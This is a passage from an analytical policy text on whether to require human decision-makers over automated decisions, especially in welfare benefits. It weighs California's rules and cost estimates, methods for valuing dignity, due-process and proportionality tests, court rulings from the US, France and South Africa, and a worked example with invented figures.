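The appeal exception has a different rationale. The California Privacy Protection Agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that the exception gives firms flexibility in how they address people's concerns. The conditions on the reviewer are meant to stop firms with inadequate review from using it. This explains why a firm might want the exception, but not why an appeal is an adequate substitute for an opt-out. Anyone borrowing the exception would have to make that argument. The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues offers some support, because job seekers valued an appeal slightly more than an opt-out.

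The draft had also covered decisions in which a person used the software's output as a key factor. The agency called this necessary in 2024 because people can suffer the same harms when a human decision-maker relies heavily on a machine. The final rules cover only decisions without human involvement, though a reviewer who merely clicks "approve" does not count as involved. The agency said the change would simplify compliance and match other jurisdictions, and that it might revisit the definition, but it did not withdraw its earlier view of the harm. A drafter who narrows a rule to save money should say so as openly, and should also say who loses protection.

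### What the 2024 assessment priced

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that the whole draft package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year. Most of that cost was unrelated to automated decisions.

| Part of the package | First-year cost | Cost in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million |
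| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125–250 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | none estimated |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million |

The cost estimate for automated decisions rests on very little data. The researchers assumed that each affected firm would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 per firm. They did not know how many of the 52,326 firms covered by the privacy law used software to make such decisions, so they averaged the results for 25, 50 and 100 per cent. This is equivalent to assuming that 58 per cent of firms would be affected.

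The estimate covers developers who build notices and opt-out systems, but it does not separately price the staff who hear appeals or decide the cases of people who opt out. This is the more serious gap for a human-decision requirement, because in a benefits agency those staff would probably be the largest cost.

Behnke and colleagues put a dollar value on only one benefit, a predicted fall in cybercrime, worth $1.5 billion in 2027 and $66.3 billion in 2036. In a worldwide IBM survey, organisations with poor compliance had data-breach costs 12.6 per cent above the average. Behnke and colleagues treated this correlation as causal and assumed that the audits and risk assessments would cut losses from seven kinds of cybercrime by the same percentage.

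The growth assumption is worse. The researchers projected that, without the rules, the losses Californians report to the FBI would rise from $2.4 billion in 2027 to $105.2 billion in 2036. They also assumed that victims report only a fifth of their losses, which implies total losses of about $526 billion in 2036. An estimate that depends on such growth is not a sound reason to adopt any rule. Even if the estimate were right, it would not measure the value of letting people opt out of automated decisions, because none of the priced benefit came from that part of the rules.

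For automated decisions, the assessment describes benefits without pricing them. They include better-informed consumers, less discrimination in hiring, less targeted advertising and better data. The initial statement gives four reasons for leaving the package's main benefits unpriced:

- privacy benefits are abstract
- data are limited
- firms differ in how they protect privacy and respond to rules
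- some benefits take years to appear.

These are fair reasons for not inventing a number, but the agency could still have estimated how many people would opt out or appeal, how long they would wait, and how many would get a different result.

### How the ten-year cost halved

After the agency narrowed the rules, its estimate of the package's ten-year cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Cybersecurity audits account for $3.44 billion of the final estimate, risk assessments for $621 million, automated decisions for $448 million and the updates for $328 million.

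Part of the fall reflects lighter duties. The agency cut its estimate of the hours needed for an audit by 25 per cent and for a risk assessment by 10 per cent. Another part comes from a correction to the baseline. Existing law already required reasonable security, so the agency decided that every firm should already be using a recognised cybersecurity framework, which makes an audit quicker. That correction may well be right, but it saved firms no money, because it only attributed a cost to the old law instead of the new rules.

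For automated decisions, the agency now assumed, based on its "knowledge and expertise", that the rules would affect 10 per cent of covered firms, or 5,233. The 2024 figures imply a ten-year cost for this part of about $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion, so narrowing the rules removed at least three-quarters of it. The final estimate works out at about $86,000 per affected firm over ten years, within the range of $64,000 to $101,000 implied by the earlier one, so nearly all the saving comes from counting fewer firms.

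The cost of reviewers could change the result of the analysis. Suppose each of the 5,233 firms makes 1,000 automated decisions a year, people appeal one in ten of them, and each appeal takes an hour of a reviewer's time at $50. Review would cost about $26 million a year, in addition to the roughly $45 million a year the agency estimated.

The final text also dropped an item on evaluating the need for human involvement. The agency describes the item as one example of a safeguard that a firm might identify in its risk assessment, not as a duty. It reasoned that the example no longer fitted because the rules now cover only decisions made without human involvement. This explanation is odd, because those are the decisions for which a firm should ask whether it needs a human.

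The benefits the agency priced in dollars grew from $186 billion over ten years to $282 billion, even though the rules shrank. The agency attributes this to continuing reductions in cybercrime once the rules are fully in force. Much of the increase probably comes from shifting the ten-year period from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037, which drops a year worth $1.5 billion and adds one worth $111 billion.

The agency removed several provisions that were supposed to produce unpriced benefits, including a right to opt out of profiling for advertising and a requirement that firms test some technologies for discrimination. The cost-benefit analysis did not show any reduction in these benefits because nobody had quantified them.

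The comparison with alternatives is also unreliable. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the chosen rules cost $4.8 billion, a less strict package $7.8 billion and a stricter one $19.6 billion. A less strict package should not cost more. The agency seems to have updated the figures for its own rules but not those for the alternatives. On the same form, it says the main difficulty is the "disparity between the unquantified benefits and costs", and describes the benefits as much more significant. That may be right, but readers cannot check it from the form.

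### What the critics wanted

Business and consumer groups mostly argued over which decisions the rules should cover. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected in February that the draft conflicted with rights and exemptions in existing law. Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer non-profit, asked the same month for a better definition of the technology and clearer rights to opt out and appeal. It also wanted the agency to be able to contest a firm's own weighing of risks and benefits.

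In June, Consumer Reports argued that the new, narrower definition "leaves many Californians unprotected" and asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to restore a reminder of people's rights after an adverse decision. According to the agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, other commenters still found the definition too broad, and the agency disagreed.

Consumer Reports has the stronger case on coverage if firms commonly rely on a score and have a person approve it, because a reviewer can meet the formal conditions and still change very little. The firms' case is stronger if most of those reviewers exercise real judgment. A sample of decisions showing how often reviewers departed from the software's output, and whether they were right to, would help more than further argument about the wording.

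### Cost estimates in the EU and the UK

The European Commission's estimate of the cost of human oversight under the AI Act comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), by Andrea Renda and colleagues at the think tank CEPS and its partners. The study estimates that overseeing one high-risk system costs €7,764 a year. In its proposal for the Act, the Commission rounded the estimated cost to users of such systems to a range of €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

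Renda and colleagues used a standard cost model, which multiplies the time a task takes by an hourly wage. They assumed standard times for compliance tasks and a wage of €32, about the average labour cost in the information and communication sector. At that wage, €7,764 pays for about 243 hours a year, or roughly one hour per working day.

Whether 243 hours is enough depends on what the overseer has to do. If a system handles 10,000 energy subsidies a year, the overseer has 87 seconds for each, or nearly 15 minutes each if they look only at the 1,000 terminations. The estimate does not rise with the number of cases, so it is suitable for costing a duty to oversee the system as a whole, but not a rule that a caseworker must review every decision.

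The study's total for the Act's five main requirements was €29,277, about 17 per cent of the €170,000 cost of developing a typical system. Critics of the Act used that percentage to predict very large costs for European industry. CEPS researchers replied that the figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only to firms that did none of the required work already. The cost estimates for California's cybersecurity audits had the same baseline problem. A public authority whose staff already monitor their software would pay much less than €7,764 extra.

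In 2024 the UK had the opposite task of assessing a law that loosened the rules. The government estimated that its data bill, which became the 2025 Act, would benefit the economy by about £10 billion over ten years. That total covers the whole bill, including digital identity, schemes for sharing customer data and a national map of underground pipes and cables, so it is not evidence for the bill's changes to automated decisions.

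A separate assessment of those changes would have to count both what organisations save by running fewer manual processes and what people lose when a machine may decide first. Dignity is an unpriced benefit when a government introduces a human-decision requirement and an unpriced cost when it removes one, so leaving it out biases the result against the requirement in both cases. An official who includes dignity in one case should include it in the other.

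### Pricing dignity by survey

U.S. federal agencies have had explicit permission to consider dignity since January 2011, when President Obama signed Executive Order 13563. The order directs them to quantify costs and benefits as accurately as possible, but also lets them consider, and discuss in words, "values that are difficult or impossible to quantify, including equity, human dignity, fairness" and distributional effects. It does not define dignity or explain how much weight to give it. An agency can use a survey to put a price on dignity, describe it without a price, or calculate how much it would have to be worth for the rule's benefits to justify its costs.

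A willingness-to-pay survey might ask people to choose between two versions of an energy-subsidy scheme. In one, software ends a household's subsidy without a hearing. In the other, a caseworker hears the household first, and everyone's energy bill rises by an amount the researchers vary at random. If half the respondents choose the hearing at $4 a year and few do at $20, the researchers can estimate what the hearing is worth to a typical household.

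The amount people say they would pay for a human decision-maker may reflect more than dignity. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness accounted for more than half of people's preference for a human. Someone who would pay $4 for a hearing may be paying mostly for fewer mistakes, and an analyst who adds that $4 to the value of the mistakes prevented would then count the same benefit twice. The survey should therefore state the error rates and hold them equal, or vary them separately as Wang and colleagues did.

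People who depend on help with heating bills can't pay much for anything, so asking what they would pay for a hearing would put a low price on their dignity. Asking how much compensation they would need to give up a hearing they already have usually produces a much higher figure. Which question to ask depends on whether the household already has a right to the hearing, and a survey can't settle that.

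An analyst can avoid some of these problems by measuring the value of human review in errors avoided instead of money. In the hiring experiment, adding an appeal to a human attracted job seekers a little over half as much as cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points did. If each percentage point is worth the same, they valued the appeal about as much as an 11-point cut. This comparison doesn't depend on income. But it still reflects what people want, which may differ from what an agency owes them, and it comes from hiring, so it may not apply to other decisions.

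### Bayefsky's alternative

Rachel Bayefsky makes the fullest case against pricing dignity in *Dignity as a Value in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2014), which discusses what agencies should do with the 2011 order. Dignity usually implies that people have equal worth, but willingness to pay varies with wealth, so a price based on it would put a higher value on sparing a rich person humiliation than on sparing a poor one. Pricing also implies that a person could trade dignity for enough of something else, which many people who appeal to dignity deny.

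An agency could fix the first problem by applying one average value to everyone, as it does for reductions in the risk of death. The second problem would remain, because the agency would still be putting a price on dignity.

Bayefsky's alternative is "qualitative specificity". The agency gives no price but describes exactly which dignity interest is at stake, who has it and how the rule would affect it. For an energy subsidy, "the rule promotes dignity" would fail this standard. A better entry might read:

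Each year about 1,000 households would speak to a caseworker before losing their subsidy. They could dispute the facts or ask for more time, and the caseworker could agree. About 2,000 new applicants would wait three weeks longer for a decision, and nobody would hear from them during that time.

The harm a rule does to people's dignity matters as much as the dignity it protects, but agencies tend to describe the protection and overlook the harm. For example, a rule that requires a human decision-maker may mean that people have to explain their finances to an official.

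This method gives decision-makers much better information than a vague appeal to values, but it doesn't set a limit on what they should spend. An agency that pays for hearings at $50 each but refuses at $5,000 has acted as if a hearing were worth something between the two. Defenders can reply that a budget forces such choices on everyone and that making them doesn't turn dignity into a commodity. That is a fair reply about what dignity is, but someone still has to decide whether a $500 hearing costs too much.

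### Break-even analysis and the accessible toilets

Break-even analysis asks how large the unpriced benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost:

> Break-even value per person = (cost of the rule − its priced benefits) ÷ number of people who receive the unpriced benefit

The best-known example involving dignity comes from the US Justice Department's 2010 standards on access for disabled people. Two requirements, for single-user toilet rooms whose doors open in different directions, called for more clear space around the toilet to make it easier to move across from a wheelchair. For both, the costs exceeded the benefits the department could price. It had left out the value of safety, independence and avoiding stigma and humiliation, so it calculated what these would have to be worth for the benefits to match the costs.

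| | More heavily used type of room | Less used type of room |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost beyond priced benefits | $32.6 million | $19.14 million |
| Uses a year by people with relevant disabilities | 677 million | 8.7 million |
| Break-even value per use | just under 5 cents | about $2.20 |

The department concluded that people with disabilities would value these benefits at more than the break-even amounts. That is hard to disagree with at 5 cents a visit. It is still plausible at $2.20, but it depends more on judgment, and the department did not ask disabled people what they thought. Both results also depend on the experts' estimates of how often people would use the rooms. If the less used rooms had a tenth as many visits, the break-even value would be $22.

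California's agency could have done the same calculation. Its final cost estimate for automated decisions is about $45 million a year, and the agency put no dollar value on the benefits. The result depends almost entirely on who receives the benefit. The table keeps the earlier assumption of 1,000 decisions per firm and also assumes that one person in a hundred opts out or appeals.

| Who is assumed to benefit | People a year | Break-even value per person |
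|---|---|---|
| Every Californian | 39.1 million | $1.14 |
| Everyone who faces a covered decision | 5.2 million | $8.56 |
| Only those who opt out or appeal | 52,330 | $856 |

A supporter of the rules would quote the first figure, and an opponent would quote the last. The choice of figure should depend on the dignity reason for the rules. If firms wrong people by giving them no alternative to a machine, everyone who faces such a decision benefits from having one, and the middle figure is right. If people are owed a hearing, only those who get one benefit, and the last figure is right. The first figure is right only if all Californians benefit from living under such a rule, including those it never affects. The agency should choose which group to count when it states the dignity reason, before it knows the result.

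Break-even analysis only partly avoids Bayefsky's objection. Anyone who accepts or rejects a threshold still compares dignity with money, but they don't have to claim to know dignity's exact dollar value. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal rules when the 2011 order appeared, defends the method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He says it works best when an agency can set a lower or upper bound on the missing value, for instance by comparing similar cases. For a benefits hearing, an agency could look at what the state already pays for hearings over comparable sums.

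### Can unpriced dignity justify any rule?

An agency that wants a rule can list its costs, add that it protects dignity, and declare that the benefits are greater, and nobody can prove the agency wrong. California's remark that the unpriced benefits are "much more significant" than the unpriced costs is open to this objection, because California could have written the same sentence about a rule ten times as expensive.

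Some defenders reply that leaving dignity out is also a judgment, because it sets dignity's value at zero. They are right, so the lack of a price isn't a reason to ignore a benefit. But their argument doesn't show that dignity's value is large enough to justify a particular rule.

A better reply is that an agency can compare rules without putting a price on dignity, by asking whether a cheaper rule would give the same people the same treatment. If a telephone call before a termination lets a household make its case as well as a formal hearing would, dignity cannot justify the extra cost of the hearing. An agency could use this test to reject many expensive rules, but not to choose between the cheapest adequate rule and no rule at all.

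Break-even analysis can help with that last choice if the agency sets a threshold in advance. It could state that it would pay up to $100 for each household that gets a real hearing, explain why, and then estimate the cost. A rule that cost $400 per household would fail. Without a threshold, officials can justify almost any result by saying that dignity is worth more.

The objection therefore applies to a bare assertion of dignity, but not to every benefit without a monetary value. To check whether an assessment's author has weighed dignity against costs, a reader can ask for an example of a rule that would protect dignity but still cost too much. If the author can't describe one, dignity was not weighed against the costs.

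### Which American guidance applies

Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies on analysing rules. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed the budget office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. Federal analysts therefore work from the 2003 circular and any later memoranda from the budget office. Executive Order 13563, which refers to human dignity, remained in force after that change.

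The return to the 2003 text changes the treatment of dignity less than it changes discounting and the weight given to effects on poorer people. The 2003 text tells agencies to discuss important effects that they can't quantify and to say which matter most and why. Where those effects are likely to be important, it recommends a "threshold" or break-even analysis. It also allows agencies to regulate to protect privacy or personal freedom, even without a market failure. It discounts future effects at 3 and 7 per cent a year, while the 2023 version used a main rate of 2 per cent. The 2023 version also let agencies give more weight to gains and losses for poorer people, which could have affected the analysis of a rule about welfare benefits.

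Executive Order 14192 creates a bigger obstacle. An agency that issues a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal and offset the new costs with savings. These limits apply to costs, regardless of the benefits. A rule requiring a human decision-maker could easily pass a break-even test and still not be issued because the agency had found nothing to cut.

None of this binds the states. California's form says that state rulemaking law does not specifically require officials to estimate benefits in dollars, though it encourages them to. A drafter in a state agency can choose among the three methods and could reasonably combine two of them. The drafter would describe the treatment at stake precisely enough to count who receives it, then calculate what that treatment would have to be worth to justify the rule's cost.

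## Weighing by due process and rights tests

Suppose an agency could save each of two million taxpayers 50 cents by ending hearings for the 1,000 households that lose an energy subsidy each year. A cost-benefit analysis compares the total savings of $1 million with what the hearings are worth. If the savings are larger, the analysis supports ending the hearings, however badly this treats the households.

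That total is the wrong test if the households have a right to be heard. A few rights are absolute, but most can be overridden for strong reasons, and many small savings for other people may not be a strong enough reason. A drafter needs to check whether a constitution, treaty or statute protects the household's claim, and what it protects. A right to social assistance, for example, protects access to the money and does not automatically guarantee a human decision-maker.

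Orwat and colleagues make a related distinction between risk-based and rights-based regulation. In the first, duties grow with the level of risk, as they do across Canada's four impact levels. Rights-based regulation applies the same rules whatever the risk, so an agency could not skip the hearing because its software was unusually accurate.

### Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by using a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge, a disabled worker, was receiving federal disability benefits. In 1972, a state agency sent Eldridge a questionnaire, obtained reports from a doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that it planned to end the benefits. Eldridge disputed part of the agency's account by letter, but the payments stopped after July. Eldridge sued, arguing that the government had to hold a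 hearing first. The Court had required such a hearing before officials cut off welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It told judges to consider three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

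The Court thought that disability recipients usually needed the money less than welfare recipients did, because eligibility did not depend on financial need. It also thought that officials could judge medical reports on paper more easily than they could judge a claimant's honesty. Most people would ask for a hearing if payments continued until it took place, and the cost might eventually come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

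Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the assumption about need speculative. Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture, and parents and children were sleeping in one bed. Anyone in Eldridge's position would have waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing.

The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Among people who appealed to a hearing after a second refusal, 58.6 per cent won. Of all denials, 12.2 per cent were reversed at some stage, or 3.3 per cent excluding reversals when the agency first reconsidered a case. The Court treated these figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal. The figures also leave out errors that nobody appealed.

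A doctor and a trained examiner had assessed Eldridge, with no machine involved, so the ruling is not a precedent for or against human decision-makers. But courts use the same test for procedures of all kinds, and a lawyer could apply it to human review of automated refusals.

### The test as an inequality

The Court did not write a formula, but its reasoning is close to this one:

> Require the extra procedure if: harm from a wrongful denial × reduction in the chance of one > added cost per case

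In the energy-subsidy example, caseworkers who review 1,000 terminations restore 60 subsidies rightly and 30 wrongly, so review reduces the chance of a wrongful termination by 6 percentage points. Assume that each review costs $40 and that a restored subsidy pays $100 a month for six more months. A wrongful termination then costs the household $600 in payments and an assumed $900 in hardship.

| Form of review | Value of errors avoided | Added cost | Result |
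|---|---|---|---|
| A quick review before payments stop | $90,000 | $58,000 | Passes |
| A review that takes a month, while payments continue | $90,000 | $138,000 | Fails |
| A quick review, where households can already recover the money by a fast appeal, cutting the harm to $500 | $30,000 | $58,000 | Fails |

The month-long review fails because the agency pays $80,000 to the 800 households that no longer qualify, twice what it spends on caseworkers. A cost-benefit analyst would usually treat those payments as a transfer from taxpayers to households, not as a loss to society. If the agency leaves out all payments, the review passes because it avoids $54,000 of hardship for $40,000 of staff time. An agency could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same rule depending on whether it counts the payments.

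The test offers limited protection in unusual cases, because the Court held that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" should shape procedures. This conflicts with the right to be an exception that Cen and Raghavan propose. The Court has also never settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection as people who already receive a benefit.

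A result under the test can become outdated. *Adaptable Due Process* argues that courts may need to reweigh the factors for welfare, because recipients find automated terminations hard to challenge and have lost much of their access to free lawyers. By contrast, *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai 2022) argues that automated decisions would easily pass the test if they reduced errors and worked more efficiently, and that due process might eventually require algorithms. Both arguments apply the test soundly. If reviewers find almost nothing to correct, the left side of the inequality falls close to zero.

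### Mashaw's criticism and the replies

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw objected that the Court had focused on technique and neglected questions of value. The inequality has no term for how the process treats Eldridge, so it assigns no value to a hearing that never changes a result. Mashaw wanted judges to consider the different theories of value behind due process, including individual dignity and equality as well as overall welfare.

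Mashaw later developed a "dignitary theory", which holds that a fair procedure protects people's self-respect, for instance by letting them take part and by following rules they can understand. In *Constitutional Calculus*, Tribe (1985) attacked the Supreme Court's utilitarian reasoning more broadly, because he thought it paid too little attention to the distribution of wealth and power.

One reply is that judges can add dignity to the calculation. The Court counted society's "increased assurance that the action is just" among the benefits of a safeguard. The benefits of the month-long review above fall $48,000 short of its costs, so it would pass if being heard were worth at least $48 to each of the 1,000 households. This break-even analysis lets judges count the dignity that the Court left out, but Bayefsky's objection to trading dignity still applies.

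Lawson, Ferguson and Montero, in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood!*, defend the case differently. They think lawyers have misread it, and they treat its three factors as a common language for arguing about fairness, not a formula. Their reading allows a lawyer to argue from dignity. But in practice, a judge who works through the factors can easily miss a consideration that is not among them.

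The most serious objection to Mashaw is that dignity sets no obvious limit on how much process people are owed. A longer hearing with a kinder official would nearly always be more respectful. A theory of dignity therefore has to specify the minimum that everyone must receive. A court can enforce the precise statement recommended earlier for the energy subsidy, and the agency can use it to judge when it has done enough.

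### Proportionality

European courts and many human rights bodies use proportionality to decide whether a government may limit a right. The government must have a legitimate aim, and the measure must help to achieve it. There must be no less restrictive measure that would be equally effective. The gain must also justify the harm to the people affected.

A drafter may have to defend either a requirement that a human make the decision or the lack of one. A company might claim that the requirement limits its freedom to do business, or applicants might complain that it delays their payments. Without it, a household might claim that the agency took away its income unfairly.

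| Step | Defending the requirement | Defending its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Preventing wrongful terminations or giving households a hearing | Preventing fraud or paying people faster |
| Suitability | Reviewers can change results, or at least provide a real hearing | The software can tell who qualifies |
| Necessity | Nothing less burdensome, such as review only for households that object, would work as well | Nothing gentler, such as a telephone call before each termination, would control fraud as well |
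| Balance | The protection justifies the extra cost and delay | The savings justify what households lose |

Because the necessity step comes first, a rule can fail before anyone compares its total costs and benefits. At the balance step, judges look at how severely the measure affects each person, so they may reject one that seriously harms a few people even when the total gain is larger.

Proportionality also shifts the burden of justification to the government, which generally has to defend a limit on a right, although courts allow it some leeway. If nobody knows whether reviewers catch errors, that uncertainty counts against the government whether it adopts the requirement or automates without one. An agency that has tested its own reviewers is in a much better position in both cases.

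In 2020, a Dutch court ruled against the law behind the fraud-detection system SyRI at the balance step. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim, but it found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the right to private life, mainly because the government disclosed too little for anyone to check how the system worked. The law failed even though officials decided what to do about the people SyRI flagged.

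A drafter should be careful about turning such rulings into general rules. Orwat and colleagues point out that judges interpret rights after the event and in a particular context, which makes their reasoning hard to convert into standards that apply in advance.

### France: automation with safeguards

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council reviewed the law that allowed public bodies to decide individual cases by algorithm alone. A group of senators had objected that officials would give up their powers to programs that could define their own rules. The Council upheld the law because of its safeguards:

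- The agency must tell people that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If legal secrecy prevents this, the agency may not decide by algorithm alone.
- People can ask the agency to reconsider, and it may not then rely on the algorithm alone.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health records.
- The agency must control the algorithm well enough to explain to people in detail how it handled their case. This rules out deciding solely by a program that can change its own rules without the agency's approval.

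The Council asked whether the safeguards were adequate, without working through the four steps of proportionality, and it accepted an initial decision made with no human involved. The ruling is therefore good support for a right of appeal to a person, but it counts against any claim that French constitutional law requires a human to make every administrative decision. The duty to explain may be the strictest condition. An agency could meet it for a formula that checks income against a limit, but would probably struggle with a large language model, even one that never changed after launch.

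### South Africa: automated checks on a social grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults of working age with almost no income. People must apply online. Software checks government databases and the applicant's bank account, and it counts any deposit as income, even a loan or money held for a relative. Income above R624 in a month disqualifies the applicant. The rules did not allow new evidence on appeal. Two organisations challenged the system, citing a research unit's estimate that outdated unemployment data had caused 35 per cent of eligible claimants, about 4.5 million people, to be wrongly rejected.

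In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) agreed that a government handing out public money needs checks against fraud and waste. But the checks must be reasonable and fair, and the government may not use them to save money by keeping eligible people off the grant. Twala found that the database checks did not meet this standard and that the "fully automated" bank check also breached the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance.

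Twala relied on reasonableness and rationality rather than the four steps above, but the findings would fit them. Excluding eligible people to stay within a budget is not a legitimate aim, and a check that cannot distinguish wages from a loan is poorly suited to finding people with an income.

The ruling supports a human-decision requirement less than its description of the bank check suggests. The applicants wanted in-person applications, a narrower definition of income and the chance to present new evidence on appeal, but had not asked for a human decision-maker. As with Robodebt, caseworkers applying the same rule would have made the same mistakes. Twala even criticised the rules for giving officials unfettered discretion when the databases and the bank check disagreed. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley reads the case similarly in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide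 who gets a social grant* (2026), concluding that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring.

The government appealed. *South Africa* (Damons, 2026) describes the hearing of 25 August 2026, where the government's lawyer argued that the system covers about 15 million people and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". Judges questioned why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at an office.

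The argument about paralysis is plausible if a person has to review everyone every month. At five minutes each, that would take about 8,300 full-time staff. The argument is much less plausible for a right of appeal. About 6.5 million of the people in the system do not receive the grant. If 5 per cent of them disputed the result each month and each dispute took 20 minutes, the agency would need about 720 staff. The necessity step requires this kind of comparison. The Treasury's warning that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year does not support the argument about paralysis, because that figure is for a larger grant and a higher income limit, not human review.

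Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet ruled as of 25 November 2026. Until the court rules, a drafter who cites the High Court's judgment should add that it is under appeal.

### Coglianese and Lai's three ways to choose

Officials often have to choose between human and digital decisions before any court is involved. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, by Coglianese and Lai, describes three ways to make that choice. Officials can balance the *Mathews* factors, choose the process with the larger net benefit, or use multi-criteria analysis, in which they judge both processes against a checklist. Coglianese and Lai prefer the checklist because they consider it the most practical.

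Officials would first ask whether digital decisions are feasible. An agency needs staff, computing power, a precise goal, and plenty of data that match the people it will judge. A precise goal has become less necessary since 2022, because current language models can apply a standard written in ordinary words. But the agency still needs a precise definition of a correct decision to test the model. If digital decisions are feasible, officials would then compare how well each process does the task, how it treats the people directly affected, and how it affects everyone else.

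A checklist leaves open how much each item should count. The table below compares two processes for ending energy subsidies, using invented scores out of 10 and two sets of weights.

| Criterion | Software alone | Caseworker hears the household | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7 | 8 | 40% | 40% |
| Speed | 9 | 4 | 25% | 10% |
| Low cost | 9 | 3 | 25% | 10% |
| Being heard | 2 | 9 | 10% | 40% |
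| **Total for software** | | | **7.5** | **5.4** |
| **Total for caseworker** | | | **5.9** | **7.5** |

The two sets of weights produce different winners from the same scores. If accuracy keeps 40 per cent of the weight, and speed and cost share the rest equally, the winner changes when being heard gets about 23 per cent. Two officials who agree on every fact could therefore choose different processes if one gives being heard 20 per cent and the other gives it 25.

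Officials can still use the checklist, but they should do so carefully. They should publish the weights before they see the scores, and report the weight at which the result would switch. They should also define the scale, because if a score of 10 for accuracy means "the better of these two processes", a difference of five errors a year looks as large as a difference of 500.

In a weighted total, good scores on some criteria can also make up for a very bad score on another. Software that gave nobody a hearing would still win under the first set of weights. An official who thinks a hearing is a right should set a minimum score for it and reject any process below that minimum, whatever its total.

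### Factor, absolute limit or threshold

A rule can treat dignity as one factor among others, as an absolute limit, or as a limit that applies unless keeping it causes enough harm. The choice matters most if machines become far more accurate than people. Suppose new software would wrongly end 10 energy subsidies a year, while caseworkers deciding alone would still wrongly end 120.

If dignity is treated as one factor among several, it has to be weighed against 110 more wrongful terminations. At $1,500 each, these come to $165,000, so across 1,000 households a hearing would have to be worth at least $165 per household, before staff costs. As the software improves, the cost of keeping the caseworker as sole decision-maker rises, and at some point this approach favours the machine. A scoring table can hide this change because accuracy cannot score above 10. Under the second set of weights, even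 perfect software would score 6.6 against the caseworker's 7.5.

If dignity is an **absolute limit**, it requires a human decision however accurate the machine becomes. German constitutional law treats human dignity this way. In 2006 the constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, because the state would have treated the innocent passengers as mere objects. Few people would put a benefits claimant who gets no hearing in the same category as those passengers. Anyone who does must accept that 110 more households will wrongly lose their subsidies, and has to explain to them why the agency's method matters more than the result.

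However, the number of households that wrongly lose their subsidies depends on how the limit is worded. "Only a person may decide" excludes the software. "Nobody loses a subsidy unless a person has heard them and agreed" lets the agency also require the software's agreement. No more than 10 households would then wrongly lose their subsidies, because the software would block the caseworkers' other mistakes. There would be more wrongful grants, since either the caseworker or the software could keep a payment going. A defender of an absolute limit should therefore almost always prefer the second wording.

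**As a threshold**, dignity takes priority over ordinary savings but not over serious harm. The rule might require a hearing unless that would cause more than 50 additional wrongful terminations a year, in which case the software could decide alone. This fits how many people think about rights, but it is hard to explain why 50 households should be too few and 51 enough. One answer is that the law often draws such lines, as with speed limits and voting ages, and that a rough line can be better than none.

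A government can also manipulate a threshold. An agency that hires too few caseworkers will create long queues, and can then cite the queues as the harm that justifies dropping the hearing. The rule should therefore count only harm that would remain if the agency had reasonable funding and provided hearings in the least costly way.

An absolute limit is easier to defend when an agency is ending a payment than when it is granting one. An agency that cannot hold a hearing in time can always obey the limit by continuing to pay, which costs money but keeps households from losing heat. If the same limit covered new claims, applicants would receive nothing until a caseworker reviewed their claims, even if software could have approved them correctly the same day.

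## A worked case: a benefits agency chooses among three rules

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year for a cash benefit, and 70,000 of the claimants qualify. It could adopt one of three rules:

- Rule A lets a machine decide every claim.
- Rule B lets the machine approve claims, but a caseworker must review every denial it proposes.
- Rule C has a caseworker decide every claim.

The numbers in this case are invented, and a real agency would have to replace them with its own. A wrongful denial costs society $2,000 in hardship and ill health. A wrongful grant costs only $500, because most of an overpayment is a transfer. Each human decision or review costs $60. The calculation does not include appeals.

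The machine wrongly denies 4 per cent of eligible people and wrongly approves 4 per cent of the others, which produces 31,600 denials in total. Under Rule B, caseworkers overturn 60 per cent of the wrongful denials but also 3 per cent of the correct ones. Under Rule C, caseworkers wrongly deny 7 per cent of eligible people and wrongly approve 6 per cent of the others. They also take 20 days longer, which costs each eligible person $2 a day.

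| | Rule A: machine decides | Rule B: person reviews denials | Rule C: people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 2,800 | 1,120 | 4,900 |
| Wrongful grants | 1,200 | 2,064 | 1,800 |
| Cost of wrongful denials | $5.60m | $2.24m | $9.80m |
| Cost of wrongful grants | $0.60m | $1.03m | $0.90m |
| Staff | none | $1.90m | $6.00m |
| Delay | none | none | $2.80m |
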